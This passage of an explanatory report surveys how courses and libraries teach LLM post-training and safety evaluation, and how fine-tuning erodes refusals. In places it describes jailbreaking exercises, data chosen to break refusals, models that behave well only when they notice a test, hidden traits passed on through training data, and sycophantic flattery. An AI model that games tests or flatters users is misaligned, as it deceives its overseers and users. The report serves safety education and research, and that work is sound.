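| What does the reward or label measure? | Whether a maths answer is correct and in the right format | Which of two answers a human rater preferred | Which of two answers is better, for example in helpfulness, safety or style |
| What earns the marks? | Code, accuracy curves, short discussions and a leaderboard | Code, results on four tests, and comments on examples | Correct code, experimental design, analysis, reproducibility and writing |
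| Do students see the method fail? | Partly: they check the reward program's mistakes and test a misleading prompt | Yes: they read unsafe responses and attack the model | Yes: they must look for failures that DPO introduces |
| Does anyone use the result to accept or block a model? | Only for accuracy, with minimums of 15% and 25% | No | No, though teams describe the model's limitations in a short model card |

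Judging by the topics alone, all three assignments teach post-training and two teach DPO. The last row is the weakest for safety. None of the three has students decide what share of unsafe responses would be too high, although the Ohio State teams and the students who do the Stanford supplement have the numbers. A final question asking whether they would release the model, and why, would take almost no work to add.

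These assignments show that an instructor can fit SFT, DPO and a safety comparison into one term's project. They come from well-resourced universities whose instructors publish their materials, so they may not reflect what most students do.

### What the code from systems courses contains

Nobody seems to have collected AI students' code and counted how many of them test for safety, but security researchers have done the equivalent for C. A year before their textbook audit, Almansoori and colleagues gathered 760,581 lines of code from computer systems courses at 16 of the 20 highest-ranked American research universities. Some of it came from course websites, and the rest came from 295 public GitHub repositories belonging to 253 students.

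Students usually add their own code to files that instructors hand out, so the researchers had to work out who had written what. They attributed code to the instructor if a whole file appeared in more than one student's repository or if several students shared the same block of ten lines. Everything else counted as student code. They then ran Flawfinder, a program that searches for the names of risky functions without running the code.

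| | Students | Instructors |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 567,342 | 193,239 |
| Flagged uses | 3,099 | 4,238 |
| Flagged uses per thousand lines | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Exploitable strcpy calls, out of 20 sampled | 8 | 8 |
| Safe strcpy calls, out of 20 sampled | 6 | 8 |

Instructors used the flagged functions four times as often as students did. The count includes some milder risks, such as atoi, which turns text into a number and was the most common flagged function in both groups. Counting only the five most dangerous functions lowers the rates to about 12.2 per thousand lines for instructors and 3.3 for students. Part of this gap may exist because starter code often reads the user's commands and opens files, which takes a lot of text handling, and leaves the more interesting logic to students.

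A flagged function isn't necessarily a vulnerability, so the researchers checked a random sample by hand. An attacker could exploit eight of the 20 strcpy calls from instructors and eight of the 20 from students. One instructor's example has the same 20-byte overflow shown at the start of this reference. With 20 calls per group, the true share of exploitable calls in each could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%, so the equal counts don't show that instructors and students are equally careless.

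The researchers also asked instructors for code that wasn't public. Four replied, but all refused to share their solutions, fearing leaks. They were also reluctant to share their examples and starter code, which they said they had written without security in mind. An instructor explaining memory understandably wants the shortest example that works, but students can't tell from the code which shortcuts are acceptable only in class.

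### Do students copy their instructors?

Almansoori and colleagues suspected that students use unsafe functions because their instructors do. To test this, they counted how often each group at a university used each function and compared the two lists of counts with a measure called cosine similarity:

```
similarity  =  Σ SⱼIⱼ / ( √ΣSⱼ² · √ΣIⱼ² )
```

Sⱼ is the number of times students used function j, and Iⱼ is the number for instructors. The score is 1 if the two groups use the functions in the same proportions and 0 if they have no functions in common. The score doesn't depend on how much each group uses them overall, so students who used strcpy three times and atoi four times would score 1 against instructors who used them 300 and 400 times.

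At four universities the similarity was above 0.9, but it could be this high without copying because C programmers everywhere tend to use the same few functions. Pooling the published counts from all 16 universities, regardless of who taught whom, still gives a similarity of about 0.93 between students and instructors (calculated for this reference). Four functions (atoi, strcpy, sprintf and strcat) make up about four-fifths of the flagged uses in both groups, and any two collections of C code with that mixture would look alike.

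The pooled figure makes a score of 0.9 at one university weak evidence that the students there learned from the instructors there. It doesn't disprove copying, because the pooled similarity would also be high if every student imitated her own instructor perfectly. The researchers wrote that their analysis could not establish causation, and that developers in general might use these functions at similar rates.

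They still thought instructors probably had some influence, because the similarity was not high everywhere and students' rates differed between universities. The first reason isn't very convincing, since we would expect low similarity at some universities if students there were not copying. The second is more promising if students use more unsafe functions where their instructors do.

Universities with more flagged uses per thousand lines of instructor code also tend, to some extent, to have more in student code. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The researchers thought five of the universities had too little instructor code for firm conclusions, and without those five the correlation is about 0.58. Both figures are this reference's own calculations. With only 11 universities, a correlation of that size could fairly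 easily be chance, but it is better evidence for the researchers' view than the similarity scores are.

Some universities were exceptions. At one, instructors used the most dangerous functions 263 times in 18,600 lines of code, while the students in the sample never used them in 31,800 lines. At another, instructors used them 77 times and students never did. Those students either learned the safer functions somewhere or had assignments that required neither kind.

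The type of assignment could explain much of the correlation. If students write a program that reads and runs typed commands, both the starter code and their own code will contain a lot of text handling. Both will contain less if the assignment is to simulate a processor's memory. Students' code would then resemble their instructors' code even if the students had picked up no habits from them.

The rule for attributing code to students or instructors may also distort the comparison. If only one student in the sample uploaded some starter code, the researchers would have counted the instructor's lines as the student's, which makes students look more like instructors than they are. If several students copied the same solution from a friend, the researchers would have counted those lines as the instructor's. A few students can also account for most of a university's total. At one university,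 the 12 students used the most dangerous functions an average of 32 times each, but the median was three.

A fairer test would compare each university's students with their own instructors and with the instructors at the other 15. This gives 16 matched comparisons and 240 mismatched ones. If students resemble their own instructors, the matched scores should be clearly higher. Other researchers can request the anonymised data, so they could run this test without collecting any new code.

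The type of assignment could explain even a clear difference, since students and instructors at the same university work on the same assignments. To rule that out, an instructor could give half of a class starter code that uses strcpy and the other half starter code that checks lengths, set both halves the same task, and then compare the code they write for the next one. The same experiment would work in a course like CS336. Half of the students would get a training script that ends with an accuracy score, the other half would get one that also runs a safety test, and the staff would count how many in each half include a safety test in a later project without being asked.

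## Online courses, tutorials and library settings

Many people who fine-tune models never took a degree course in machine learning. Suppose the insurance company's graduate changes jobs and hands her chatbot to a web developer who has never trained a model. He finds a free course, copies the script from one of its exercises and swaps in the company's data. The script calls a library, which fills in every setting he leaves out. He chooses the data and perhaps the model, but the people who wrote the course and the library chose nearly everything else.

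### A free course and its script

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and maintains widely used training libraries, runs a free course on fine-tuning language models. In *Welcome to the comprehensive (and smollest) course to Fine-Tuning Language Models!*, its staff recommend the course to software developers who want to learn quickly, and suggest spending three to four hours a week on it. Learners study evaluation early, in the second unit, before preference training in the third.

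In the third unit's practical, Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise*, learners use DPO to train SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter open model. They use the same answer pairs from Anthropic's raters as Stanford's optional supplement. In the sample pair, someone asks for English swear words and the preferred answer politely declines to list them. The script takes the first 10,000 pairs without shuffling, so the balance between "helpful" and "harmless" pairs depends on the order of the files. It then trains for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, a setting described in a code comment as "Sufficient for good alignment".

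The script then runs an "alignment test" of four questions about how to handle a disagreement with a friend, learn programming, be more productive at work, and deal with bullying. It prints the answers without scoring them or comparing them with the original model's. The training pairs taught the model to decline some requests, but none of these questions calls for a refusal, so the test would not detect a model that had stopped refusing altogether.

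To finish the Hugging Face unit, learners run benchmarks and post the results on a leaderboard. *Submit your final project!* describes the evaluation as covering helpfulness and safety. The command it supplies runs TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and tests of common sense and school science. None of these benchmarks sends the model a dangerous request.

The script also saves the model and uploads it to Hugging Face's site every 250 steps, so the model is online before the learner has run either test. That hardly matters for a course exercise, but it would matter a good deal if the web developer kept the upload line and trained on customers' claims.

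### What other courses measure

The same company's LLM Course includes an exercise on GRPO by a fine-tuning specialist who writes as mlabonne. The reward is one line of arithmetic:

```
reward  =  −| 50 − len(answer) |
```

mlabonne, in *Practical Exercise*, describes this as encouraging answers 50 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a model reads and writes. But the library passes the answers to this function as text, and Python's `len` counts the characters in a text. The best possible answer therefore has 50 characters, or about nine words. An answer of 50 tokens has roughly 200 characters and scores −150.

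The reward climbs towards zero during training either way, and mlabonne tells learners to take this as a sign that the model is learning the correct length. Learners then publish the model before the exercise has them generate any text with it. The mistake is harmless in a toy example, but it shows very well why someone should read the model's answers.

DeepLearning.AI, the online school founded by Andrew Ng, has offered a short course with Google Cloud, *Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Namjoshi, 2023), since December 2023. Learners tune Llama 2 and compare it with the original. The introduction starts by describing the harmful and false text that models pick up from the internet, but its example is whether to answer "Paris" or "Paris is the capital of France". Namjoshi, the instructor, warns that RLHF doesn't solve every problem of truthfulness and toxicity. The evaluation lesson,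 *Evaluate the tuned model*, lasts 22 minutes, nearly as long as tuning. In it, she recommends training curves and side-by-side comparisons, which produce a win rate like the graduate's.

A newer DeepLearning.AI course, *Post-training of LLMs* (Zhu, 2025), mentions a safer assistant as one possible goal, but its DPO lab, *DPO in practice*, changes a model's name instead. Learners take a small model that introduces itself as Qwen and train it on pairs in which "Deep Qwen" is the better answer and "Qwen" the worse one, after which it gives the new name. The lab clearly shows that preference training teaches whatever the pairs contain, though a learner might not think to apply that lesson to a pair containing bad advice.

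The exception is *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs* (Zhou, 2025), a longer course made with the chip company AMD. It includes lessons on reward hacking, red-teaming, monitoring, and "go/no-go" rules for deciding whether a newly trained model should replace the old one. All three university assignments compared earlier leave out that decision. Of the course's roughly four and a half hours of video, four minutes cover red-teaming and seven cover go/no-go rules. A go/no-go rule can be based on accuracy alone, so the lesson's title doesn't show what learners are taught to check.

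Lambert's free course, which accompanies his book, covers the mechanics in more depth. In his overview, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, he describes post-training as drawing out the most useful knowledge a model already has, which presents it as a way to improve capability. In *Lecture 4*, he warns of silent bugs, where training runs normally but the model learns the wrong thing. His checklist has learners watch four statistics, including how far the model has moved from its starting point. These catch a broken run, but all four could look normal while a model learned to flatter its users.

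The same lecture helps explain why beginners' exercises favour DPO. Standard RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory, which takes about 56 gigabytes for a fairly small seven-billion-parameter model before training starts. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls DPO a breakthrough in making this research accessible.

| Course | Stated goal | Data | Measure at the end | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
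| Hugging Face, DPO exercise | A preference-aligned model | Anthropic's preference pairs | Three benchmarks and a leaderboard | Truthfulness only |
| mlabonne, GRPO exercise | Fine-tune a model with GRPO | Short stories | Reward and loss | None |
| Namjoshi, RLHF | Understand RLHF and apply it | A preference set and a prompt set | Loss curves and side-by-side comparison | None listed |
| Zhu, post-training | Know when and how to use each method | Pairs about the model's name; maths problems | The new name; maths performance | None listed |
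| Zhou, post-training | Models ready for production | Several kinds, some synthetic | Custom tests and go/no-go rules | Red-teaming lesson |
| Lambert, reinforcement learning lecture | Implement, debug and run training | No fixed dataset | Four training statistics | None in the checklist |

### What the library decides

Hugging Face's script runs on TRL, the company's library for post-training. The web developer could do without most of the script, because TRL needs very little from him:

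```python
pairs = load_dataset("our-company/claim-answers", split="train")
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", train_dataset=pairs)
trainer.train()
```

These lines name a model and a set of preference pairs. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for this part of TRL, lists more than a hundred other settings, all with defaults. The table shows those that matter most here.

| Setting | What it controls | If the user leaves it out |
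|---|---|---|
| `ref_model` | The model to stay close to | The starting model |
| `beta` | The penalty for moving away from it | 0.1 |
| `learning_rate` | The size of each adjustment | 0.000001 |
| `num_train_epochs` | Passes through the data | 3 |
| `eval_dataset` | Pairs held back for testing | None |
| `eval_strategy` | When to test during training | Never |
| `compute_metrics` | Any extra measurements | None |
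| `trust_remote_code` | Whether a downloaded model may run its author's code | No |

The default β lets training turn a mild preference among raters into one the model almost always follows. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers that leave out the deadline for appealing a claim. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training to the optimum multiplies the model's starting odds of leaving out the deadline by exp(gap/β). With β at 1, that factor is 1.5, so a model that began evenly split would leave out the deadline 60% of the time. With β at the default of 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model would leave it out 98% of the time. A real run may stop short of that or overshoot it.

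During training, TRL reports the loss, the gap in implicit reward between better and worse answers, and the share of pairs in which the better answer has the higher reward. If the user supplies an `eval_dataset` and turns on evaluation with `eval_strategy`, TRL also reports these figures for pairs the model hasn't trained on. All of them can improve while the model becomes less likely to give the better answer. If both answers in a pair start with a probability of 1%, and training cuts the better one to 0.5% and the worse one to 0.05%, TRL counts the pair as a success, although the model is now half as likely to give the answer that raters liked. The lost probability has gone to answers that no rater compared. This example is plausible because DPO typically works by making the worse answers less likely, as Hugging Face notes on the same page.

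The default for `trust_remote_code` is the only one in the table that guards against an attacker. A downloaded model can come with its own code, and TRL won't run that code unless the user allows it. Nothing comparable protects the model's behaviour. The web developer would have to add something like this himself:

```python
share = unsafe_share(trainer.model, harmful_requests)
if share > 0.02:
    raise SystemExit("Do not release")
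```

TRL has no function called `unsafe_share`. A practitioner would have to write it, collect the harmful requests, choose a way to judge the replies and justify the 2% limit. Thinking Machines' rival library makes this a little easier. Its *DPO guide* reports much the same training figures as TRL, then gives a command for evaluating the finished model with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

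Hugging Face has fair reasons to leave a refusal test out of TRL, its training library. Its engineers can't know whether a user is training a claims assistant, a chess commentator or a model meant to write attacks for a red team. A general test that ran automatically might also reassure people whose real risks it didn't cover. But TRL could still run a short test before and after training and print both scores, with a setting to turn it off.

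Ready-made components can also introduce dangers. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students connect a language model to a database using a toolkit from LangChain, a popular framework. The model looks up a user's record as intended, but it will also delete the whole table on request. Students then replace the toolkit with a tool that runs a single fixed query and accepts only letters and digits.

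The repair works, but it still pastes the username into the query, so its safety depends entirely on that check. A student who later removed the check to allow a name like O'Brien would make the query vulnerable to SQL injection again. A parameterized query would have avoided this.

### What fine-tuning does to earlier safety training

The missing refusal test matters because fine-tuning often weakens a model's original safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers with nothing malicious added. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from about 5% to just over 30%.

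A later paper by Qi and different colleagues offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where the model either begins a refusal or doesn't. Ordinary fine-tuning data consist of answers that start the task immediately, so training on them changes those same tokens the most. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the opening tokens, the model kept more of its safe behavior.

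Some apparently harmless training data weaken a model's refusals much more than others. Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched ordinary datasets for the examples most likely to have this effect, and many turned out to be lists, bullet points or maths questions. After training on 100 of the selected examples, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on 100 random examples. The web developer's data contain numbered steps for filing a claim, so they might resemble the selected examples more than he would guess.

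In 2025, however, Minseon Kim and colleagues argued that poor training settings cause much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. If they are right, the learning rate affects how safe the model is. Hugging Face's exercise uses half of TRL's default rate, but the comment beside it gives stability as the reason.

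In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (March 2026) reported a result that goes against the earlier ones. He studied agents, models that use tools over several steps, and counted harmful actions instead of harmful answers. He trained them for safety with DPO and then for helpfulness, and the safety training persisted. However, all his training schedules ended up near a single straight line along which more helpfulness meant less safety.

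The results may differ because DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, while the SFT in the earlier experiments did not. The kind of task also differs, so identifying the cause would take a direct comparison. The results disagree enough that someone adapting a model today can't predict how their own training will affect its refusals, but testing them takes little effort.

### Copied code and safer defaults

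In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Felix Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A trained classifier labeled each snippet as secure or insecure. They found matching code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or close to 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet. A match doesn't prove that the developer copied from the site, because the developer and the person who posted the snippet could have used the same older source.

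Yasemin Acar and colleagues had already run an experiment that avoids this problem. They gave 54 Android developers the same programming tasks and assigned each to use only Stack Overflow, only the official documentation, only books, or any source they liked. The Stack Overflow group wrote code that was significantly less secure than that of the documentation and book groups, but it produced significantly more working code than the documentation group. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained secure snippets. A developer with a deadline will understandably choose the source that gets the program running, and Hugging Face's three-line example has the same appeal.

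Fischer and colleagues reported in 2019 that 99.37% of the insecure examples on Stack Overflow had a similar alternative on the site that did the same job with strong cryptography. When the researchers added warnings to the pages and pointed users to the safer versions, developers in their study wrote significantly more secure code without taking a course.

Google went further and changed a default. Apps built for Android 9, released in 2018, can't send unencrypted traffic unless their developers explicitly allow it. By late 2019, Google reported that 80% of all apps in its store blocked unencrypted traffic by default, and 90% of those built for Android 9 or later. Newer apps probably had more careful developers anyway, so the default can't take credit for the whole gap. (Experiments on password storage give a fairer test of what a tool's built-in support achieves.)

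A secure default also helps only if developers keep it. In 2021 Marten Oltrogge and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found about 99,000 with custom network security settings. Almost 89% of those were less secure than the default. Developers presumably had reasons for the changes, such as an old server that didn't support encryption.

### Coding assistants

A web developer may skip online courses and Stack Overflow and ask a coding assistant to fine-tune a model on the company's data. The assistant can write the script, choose the settings and run it. Any techniques it includes without being asked become the developer's defaults, even if the developer couldn't name them.

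Several groups have measured how often language models write insecure code. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that could be completed securely or insecurely. In 2025 it reported that 45% of the results contained a known type of vulnerability. Newer models were better at writing code that ran, but not noticeably better at security. In BaxBench, an academic test from the same year, models wrote the server side of web applications, and the test's creators could exploit about half of the programs that otherwise worked.

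Coding agents, which edit whole projects, did no better on a harder test. In December 2025 Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave agents 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers deliberately chose requests that human programmers had once implemented insecurely, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday work. Current models are much better at programming than the ones in all three tests, and may write insecure code less often.

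Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for model training, though it would be simple. A researcher could ask several assistants to write a script that fine-tunes a customer service model, repeat the request a hundred times, and count the scripts that check refusals before and after fine-tuning. The assistants have presumably learned from thousands of public scripts like Hugging Face's, so most would probably check only the loss or a win rate.

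The makers of coding assistants could change the default for every user at once by instructing the assistant to add a safety test whenever it fine-tunes a model. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about likely vulnerabilities didn't fix their agents' code, so this instruction may not work either. But adding a refusal test is easier than avoiding a subtle flaw, because it takes one extra step at the end rather than skill throughout the program.

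## Courses devoted to AI safety

Courses devoted to AI safety cover safety tests, sometimes for weeks, and teach red-teaming, interpretability and monitoring as oversight tools. However, the classes are small, and most of the students chose the subject.

### What the courses cover

Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, an influential early reading course, introduced hundreds of people to the risks of advanced AI. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs courses on alignment and governance in the same tradition, with group readings and mentored projects. Student groups use a similar format because it is cheap. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes a reading group at MIT that meets once a week for eight weeks. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) describes a programme with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week. Neither group assigns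 work between meetings.

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course by its director, Dan Hendrycks. His team wanted a course that universities could teach, with lectures and assignments, and hoped it would become the default for machine learning researchers interested in safety. They didn't assume that students already worried about human extinction, because they wanted to recruit researchers who didn't.

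Hendrycks gives monitoring its own part of the course. Five of his 23 lectures cover spotting unusual inputs, judging how far to trust a model's confidence, looking inside the network, finding hidden backdoors, and noticing behaviour that nobody trained for. Students write code to detect unusual inputs and backdoors.

Several universities now teach AI safety. Stanford (2025) offers CS120, an undergraduate introduction, and Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate seminar. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) introduces generative models and covers their risks. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) includes Carnegie Mellon's 15-783, a graduate course on trustworthy AI, in a survey of safety teaching.

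The table counts sessions on attacking, testing, interpreting or monitoring a model. The counts rely on titles and short descriptions, so they are rough.

| Course | Format | Preparation | Sessions on oversight | What students build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to ML Safety | Free online lectures and assignments | Machine learning | 7 of 23 | Five coding assignments, one of them revision |
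| BlueDot Impact | Group readings with mentors | Open to a wide range of people | Depends on the track | Depends on the track |
| MAIA, MIT | Eight weekly meetings | Self-paced introduction supplied | 2 of 8 | Nothing |
| Stanford CS120 | Lectures and weekly quizzes | Optional recap supplied | 7 of 18 | An experiment, if they choose one |
| Harvard CS 2881R | Weekly graduate seminar | A machine learning course, Python, probability and proofs | 3 of 13 | Replications and a research project |
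| UC San Diego DSC 291 | Two lectures a week | Refresher in the first lecture | 3 of 16 | Attacks in class, group homework and a project |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Graduate lectures | Graduate level | Robustness, data poisoning and jailbreaking are among the main topics | Assignments and projects |

Stanford's share is the largest. Its sessions cover red-teaming, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and scalable oversight (the problem of supervising a model whose work people can't easily check). A year earlier, Stanford (2024) scheduled two lectures on interpretability and none with red-teaming in the title.

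UC San Diego spends another four sessions on AI detectors and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output. A watermark helps a reader check whether a model wrote something. It wouldn't help the insurance company much, because a watermarked answer can still reveal a customer's address.

The reading groups can change their material faster than a university can. The spring version of MIT AI Alignment's curriculum (2026) listed tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. By the summer, the same week of the curriculum listed evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that someone is testing it. This is a problem for any safety test, because a model that behaves well only when it notices the test will pass. But participants whose course has no coding exercises may learn why a test could mislead them before they have run one.

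The Harvard course comes closest to comparing AI safety with secure programming, since its lecture on adversarial robustness includes buffer overflows and SQL injection. Boaz Barak, who teaches the course, had asked in *Call for suggestions* for ideas from other fields, naming software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

### What students build

Students at UC San Diego carry out attacks themselves, which a title like "Red Teaming" doesn't show on its own. In one class they write an attack that alters an image to fool a classifier, and in another they try to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's own assistant. Homework in groups of four counts for 40% of the grade and a project for another 25%.

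A student can pass Stanford's CS120 without running a model. The final project is worth a third of the grade and can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. This lets students from other subjects take part, but it also makes the course a little less practical than the survey by Tan and colleagues suggests. They give it their top rating for technical practice, defined as "required & substantive".

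Their survey is also inconsistent about a Princeton seminar that ran in autumn 2023, according to Hazan's *Teaching*. In the text, they say the seminar included coding projects that reproduce or extend safety papers, but their table lists only readings and talks and rates the seminar's technical practice "Limited". They call the survey illustrative and don't claim to cover the field, so it is a useful list of courses but a poor basis for statistics.

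Harvard's applicants do the most technical work before the course begins. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak told them to submit a "Homework Zero" to be considered for a seat. They had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, the effect from the Virginia Tech seminar. This would be a good exercise for the insurance graduate, but Harvard used it as an entrance test for people who already wanted to study safety.

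In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, explains that for the later assignments, students first recreated one of five safety papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. They then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) examined how a model can pick up another model's hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, from training data that contain only lists of numbers, where a developer reading the lists would find nothing wrong.

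Rinberg argues that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities can usefully find out when it stops working. Looking for such failures is a good habit to teach. Assignments in ordinary courses usually reward a higher score, but here a student can do well by showing that a published safety result is fragile.

Other graduate courses also expect students to do research. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, students state a hypothesis and choose data and metrics before writing a paper. UMass' *CS 690* bases 40% of the grade on assignments that include code and 50% on a project. Its students must already have taken classes in language processing, machine learning and security, so few will enroll by chance.

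### How safety courses treat RLHF

One might expect safety courses to teach RLHF as a safety method. They vary nearly as much as the textbooks do.

Wang's (2025) UC San Diego lecture, *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*, starts with how hard it is to write down what people want. He uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a robot whose owner orders it to cure cancer as examples. He also discusses GPT-4o's well-known flattery, which he compares to the way Instagram and TikTok recommend more of what a user liked. He introduces RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning only after these examples, and notes that the methods are "not just for safety" but also improve reasoning and instruction-following.

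That sentence is accurate, and the order of the lecture makes it more useful than it would be in an ordinary course. Students see a model that learned to please people too well before they learn about the method that trains models on the responses people prefer.

Wang also covers best-of-N, a method that needs no further training of the language model. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Take the model from the earlier example that gives out a stranger's home address 12% of the time. If it writes four answers and the reward model always scores a refusal higher, the user gets the address only when all four answers contain it:

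```
0.12⁴  ≈  0.0002
```

That is about once in 5,000 requests. If the reward model instead prefers answers that look helpful, a single answer with the address is enough:

```
1 − 0.88⁴  ≈  0.40
```

Best-of-N either nearly eliminates the leak or more than triples it, depending on the reward model. Wang suggests using a safety score as the reward. A developer could also send no answer when the best one scores below a fixed limit, which would make best-of-N an oversight tool.

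His slides list safety evaluation, critique and training as three uses for the written principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models. Using one document for all three saves work, but if the document omits a danger, neither the training nor the evaluation will cover it.

Harvard's safety course covers RLHF under the heading "Modern LLM Training". The required pre-class reading included the InstructGPT paper, two papers on training models to follow written principles, and DeepSeek's papers on GRPO and R1. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues was listed only as a further resource. So even in a course on safety, a student could learn the method without reading the paper that introduced it as safety research.

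MAIA puts RLHF in a week on outer alignment, the question of whether the goal that developers train for is the goal they want. The other topics that week are misspecified rewards, systems that exploit them, and the gap between what people intend and what they specify. RLHF could be there as a remedy for these problems or as an example of them, since the reward model is itself an imperfect specification. Both views are correct, and a good discussion leader would cover them. The following week is about models that learn a different goal from the one in training or only pretend to have learned it. RLHF may not fix these problems even if the raters are perfect.

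Stanford's CS120 has two lectures on human preferences before any on red-teaming or interpretability. Hendrycks's course, released a few months before ChatGPT, has no lecture on RLHF. The closest topic it covers is learning values from comparisons, under machine ethics. It does teach how to detect proxy gaming, so students learn about the main failure of RLHF without learning the method. A practitioner would also need an ordinary machine learning course.

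### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan and colleagues found that Japanese university courses tended to emphasise ethics and general literacy, with less practice in evaluating models. In 2024 they taught a graduate elective at a private science and engineering university to fill the gap. The course enrolled 35 students and met once a week for seven weeks, for three and a half hours each time. It included no coding, because the students had mixed backgrounds and the instructors wanted to concentrate on planning evaluations.

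The final project was a plan for dealing with a particular risk. Each team had to say who might be harmed, choose tests, set clear success criteria and justify its proposed remedy. The Stanford and Ohio State assignments, by contrast, set no safety standard for a model to meet. But the teams didn't run their tests, so they never had to decide what to do with a model that narrowly failed.

Nineteen of the 35 students answered a voluntary survey at the end. Sixteen of them (84%) said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Because the other 16 students didn't reply, the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%.

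The answers to the safety question may partly reflect satisfaction with the course, because 16 of the 19 students also answered positively about machine learning fundamentals, the range of applications, and their overall satisfaction. They may not have been the same 16 people each time, but the matching totals suggest that students who enjoyed the course rated everything highly.

Students said they found the course worthwhile, though several wanted some coding or short demonstrations and some thought there were too many guest lectures. A survey like this can't show whether they would notice a flaw in a real model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test students before and after the course or have anyone mark the reports blind, though they still call the design effective. A better test would be to give students a chatbot with several planted faults in the first week and a different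 one in the last, and count how many faults they find each time.

The only result beyond the survey was a paper that one team developed from its project, which passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper shows what the keenest students can do with such a course, but it provides little evidence about the other six teams.

### What instructors would change

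Barak wrote *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) after the first few weeks of his course. Students presented a small experiment at each lecture, and he was pleased with how much they managed in a short time, including when an approach failed. His main worry was balancing technical and philosophical material. He feared that students learn less when a class becomes too philosophical and they get too little practice. He also accepted that a course covering everything from jailbreaks to economics can't go deep into anything.

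In the university's evaluation (Harvard, 2025), some students agreed with him and asked for more technical lectures and more small projects. One student had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that so much of what followed was reading. Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall but gave the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average.

Rinberg would start the final projects earlier and publish the marking criteria in advance. He stresses how much time the course took him, and many groups needed individual meetings. Barak arranged up to $500 per final project for computing costs, though most students used much less. Rinberg asked for changes to the original papers partly so that students couldn't just have a coding agent rerun existing code. He suspected that AI tools might eventually make even this version too easy, and those tools have improved considerably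 since.

*I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* describes a much smaller course in Christchurch, New Zealand, based on BlueDot's materials. About nine people came each week, most of them computer science students. Many joined because they were interested in AI and didn't know why safety mattered. The organiser now recommends spending the first week on that question.

### Ties to AI companies

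Barak divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI, where he works on alignment. He disclosed the possible conflict of interest on the course website and invited students to raise concerns with him, his staff or the university. He also wrote that he would count the course a success if its graduates worked on safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

When Barak said that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get, a reader replied that other safety programmes had found good speakers by cold email. Barak responded by listing seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI. He added that he knew better who at OpenAI would suit a particular lecture, and that he wanted the lectures to fit together instead of having visitors give their standard talks.

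The published schedule partly supports him. The ten guests it names came from several organisations, but eight worked for companies that build frontier models, four at OpenAI and four at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other two worked at independent research organisations. Stanford's 2025 schedule is more mixed, with three of its seven guests from OpenAI or Anthropic and most of the others from universities.

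One Harvard student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the speakers. The same student thought putting nearly every meeting on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Most classmates seem to have felt differently, since 27 of 29 respondents said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students who are comfortable speaking may still rarely hear a well-informed critic of the industry.

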